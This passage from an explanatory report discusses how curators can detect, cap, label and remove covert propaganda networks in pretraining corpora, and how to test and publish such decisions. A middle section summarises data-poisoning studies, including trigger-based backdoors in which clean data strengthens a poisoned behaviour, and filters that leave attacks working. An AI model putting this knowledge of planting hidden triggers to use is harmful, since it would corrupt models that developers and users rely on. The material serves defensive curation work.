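Removing whole domains makes sense when the evidence shows that one hidden owner controls all of them. The removal should cover only content from the period when that owner controlled them. Removing a whole domain is the wrong response to planted comments.

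Keeping one copy is much safer, but the curator has to choose the right one. The *Olmo 3* pipeline keeps the most recently crawled copy. If a propaganda network republishes a newspaper's article, that rule may delete the newspaper's copy and keep the network's. A better rule would keep the copy that the others credit or, if they credit none, the one with the earliest reliable date.

A cap on a cluster's share of the text has to apply within a subject, because a cap on its share of the entire corpus would almost never take effect. Forty campaign articles of 600 words come to roughly 32,000 tokens, or one part in 190 million of a six-trillion-token training mix. But if those articles are about an obscure laboratory and the corpus contains only ten others of similar length about it, the campaign supplies 80% of the text on that subject. A cap of 20% would leave room for two of its articles.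 The curator should apply the cap after any step that repeats high-quality or widely copied documents, because that step could undo it.

Labels leave the decision to whoever trains the model. Common Crawl, for example, releases quality and topic annotations, called GneissWeb, alongside its data so that users can filter the pages themselves. A coordination label could give the type of evidence and its strength. Stranisci and Hardmeier note that the developers of Llama 3 detected toxic text without removing it and used the information at a later stage.

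Human review is practical only once the list is short. At five minutes per domain, checking the 282,000 false flags in the first example would take 23,500 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work. Checking the 700 flags from the preselected domains would take 58 hours. Reviewing connected sites together would be faster still and would show the reviewer the evidence that links them.

Most early flags will be wrong, so a curator should start by saving the clusters and labelling the sites, which are the easiest actions to undo. Where the evidence is moderate, the curator should then keep one copy or apply a cap. The curator should remove a domain only after a reviewer confirms both common control and concealment.

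### Why a smaller share may not mean a smaller effect

Capping campaign text or removing part of it will probably reduce its effect in general, but the effect may shrink much more slowly than the amount of text. Souly and colleagues found that the effect of poisoned documents depended on their number and hardly at all on their share of the data. In the brand experiment by Graf and colleagues, before instruction tuning, a tenth of the highest dose shifted the largest model almost as much as the full dose. Instruction tuning then removed most of the effect.

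Even a very thorough filter can leave an attack working. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter on 19 attacks against models that train on images paired with text. The filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. When models were trained on the filtered data, the measure of the attack's success fell to 1% or less in 13 cases but stayed higher in the other six. The filter also removed examples from datasets that contained no poison, and nobody has tested it on web text.

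Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data made a fixed amount of poisoned data more effective. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered in German. But when they mixed in 100,000 clean lists, written for other users by a model without the German instruction, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't.

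Unexpectedly, mixing poison with clean data can strengthen its effect. In a training set of 30,000 lists, the model answered in German most often, 58.7% of the time, when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and never when all of them were. The effect doesn't depend on hidden signals in numbers. In another experiment, the poison was 600 examples in which Michael asked for a bird and the answer was an obsolete bird name. Adding 20,000 clean examples with modern names raised the share of answers in a nineteenth-century style from about 8% to 72%.

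Clarke and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples alone don't show the model what the new behaviour belongs to, because the task and the name always occur together. Clean examples with the same task but without the name let the model connect the behaviour with the name. Their simplified formula for the strength of the effect is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the share of the behaviour that the model shows when it sees the trigger, n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The value of q runs from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, when they differ only in lacking the trigger. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the constants that the researchers use for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500) and q = 1, the formula gives:

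| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | L |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 100,000 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 |

Removing half of the poison would weaken the effect by less than a fifth, and removing nine tenths would leave a third of it.

In these experiments, the researchers fine-tuned two small models, with about eight billion and four billion parameters, on data they had constructed, and did not test pretraining. The effect also requires a trigger that appears only in the poisoned examples, and an ordinary political campaign may have none. A pretraining corpus already contains plenty of clean text, so the finding doesn't imply that removing part of a campaign would make the rest stronger.

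Testing suspicious pages separately can be misleading. A curator might train a small model only on a campaign's articles, see no change and wrongly conclude that the articles are harmless. The test needs to include the ordinary text that would surround them in the pretraining data.

Labels may carry a similar risk. If a curator inserts a warning tag into the text of campaign articles only, the tag could become a trigger. Clarke and colleagues propose removing or standardising source tags and templates before mixing data, although they haven't tested this. Keeping labels in a separate file avoids the problem.

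### The dispute over political sources

The case for removing covert political material is that a chatbot may repeat a claim without naming its source, so users cannot tell that, for example, the forty sites making the claim had one owner. The operators of a network like this have already distorted the balance of sources, so neutrality is not a good reason to leave their sites in the corpus.

Critics can reply that the curator's choices introduce a viewpoint. Investigators have documented Russian and Chinese operations in detail, so a filter based on known networks would mostly remove Russian and Chinese material and miss campaigns that nobody has studied. Detectors also work better in some languages than in others. A rule that looks neutral could therefore remove one side's propaganda and keep the other's. Tilde removed whole political subjects from its Russian data, which shows how easily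 a filter can remove more than propaganda.

Removing propaganda from pretraining data may also make a model worse at recognising it. This is untested, but Longpre and colleagues, cited by Stranisci and Hardmeier, found that removing toxic text made models worse at classifying it. Historians and journalists would still have the original crawl, so the loss would mainly affect people who want a model to identify or explain propaganda. A developer could reduce this loss by keeping a few labelled examples of each campaign, or by adding analyses that quote the campaign and describe who ran it.

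The dispute is sharpest in languages with little text. Graf and colleagues warn that attacks on training data put underrepresented communities at disproportionate risk, but those communities also have the most to lose from removal. For example, deleting openly state-controlled outlets would remove about a tenth of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, and there may be little independent text to replace them.

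A rule that removes sites for hidden common control is easier to defend than one that removes them for their opinions, because a curator can state the evidence and the site's owner can challenge it. The curator could remove a covert network whatever its politics, while openly political and state-controlled sites would stay in the corpus with a label or a cap. However, open propaganda would continue to influence models, and uneven detection would still lead to uneven removal unless the curator measures and corrects it.

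### Judging the result

Counting deleted pages doesn't show whether a model has improved. The most direct test is to train matched models that differ only in their data:

- one on the full corpus
- one on the corpus after the removal
- one on a corpus that has lost the same number of tokens from randomly chosen ordinary pages, in the same languages and on the same subjects

The third model is necessary because removing any large amount of text about a war may change a model's answers about it. Li and colleagues used similar controls to separate the effect of choosing the right examples from the effect of removing more data. The curator should train all three models on the same number of tokens with the same settings, and train each version several times from different random starting points to see how much the answers vary by chance.

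The tests should cover the campaign's claims, especially the obscure ones, as well as general knowledge and the ability to recognise propaganda. A curator would need roughly 1,500 different questions for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false answers from 5% to 3%. The curator should test the models before and after instruction tuning.

If the models give the same answers, the removal may have been pointless, or the test may have been too weak to detect a difference. Adding a fictional campaign to copies of the corpus, as in the Telegram experiments, would help distinguish these two explanations. If the models don't absorb even the fictional claims, the test can't show much about the real ones. Small models make such experiments affordable, but the results may not hold for larger models.

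The curator also needs to measure mistakes separately for each language and viewpoint. Reviewers should judge a sample of sites without knowing which the detector flagged. The curator can then compare how often the detector flagged honest sites in each group. Matching sites on opposite sides of a political issue by size, age and reliance on news agencies would help. A difference in how often the detector flagged sites that reviewers judged honest is much stronger evidence of bias than a difference in total flags, which could arise because one side ran more campaigns.

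To be 95% confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 0.3% of honest sites in a language, a curator would have to check about 1,000 honest sites and find no false flags. Some languages don't have that many honest sites, which is a reason to review each flagged site in those languages individually before deleting it.

Outsiders can check these decisions only if the developer publishes them. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now tend not to release their filtering scripts or the results. Common Crawl sets a more open precedent by publishing the full list of publishers' legal requests to opt out of its archive. A removal log could list each domain, the dates affected, the kinds of evidence, the action taken and the date of the decision.

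If the curator published the full record, operators could use the exact thresholds to avoid detection, and a false accusation could damage a small publisher. A list of sites that secretly share an owner could also expose dissidents to their government. The curator could instead publish only reviewed decisions, without the thresholds or any connections that might put somebody in danger, and let an independent auditor see everything.

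An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision. The owner of the removed pages needs to know what kind of evidence led to the removal, and could respond with a syndication contract, a list of branches or proof of a change of ownership. The developer should notify owners early enough to consider appeals and restore pages before training begins, because a later appeal can only change the data for the next model.
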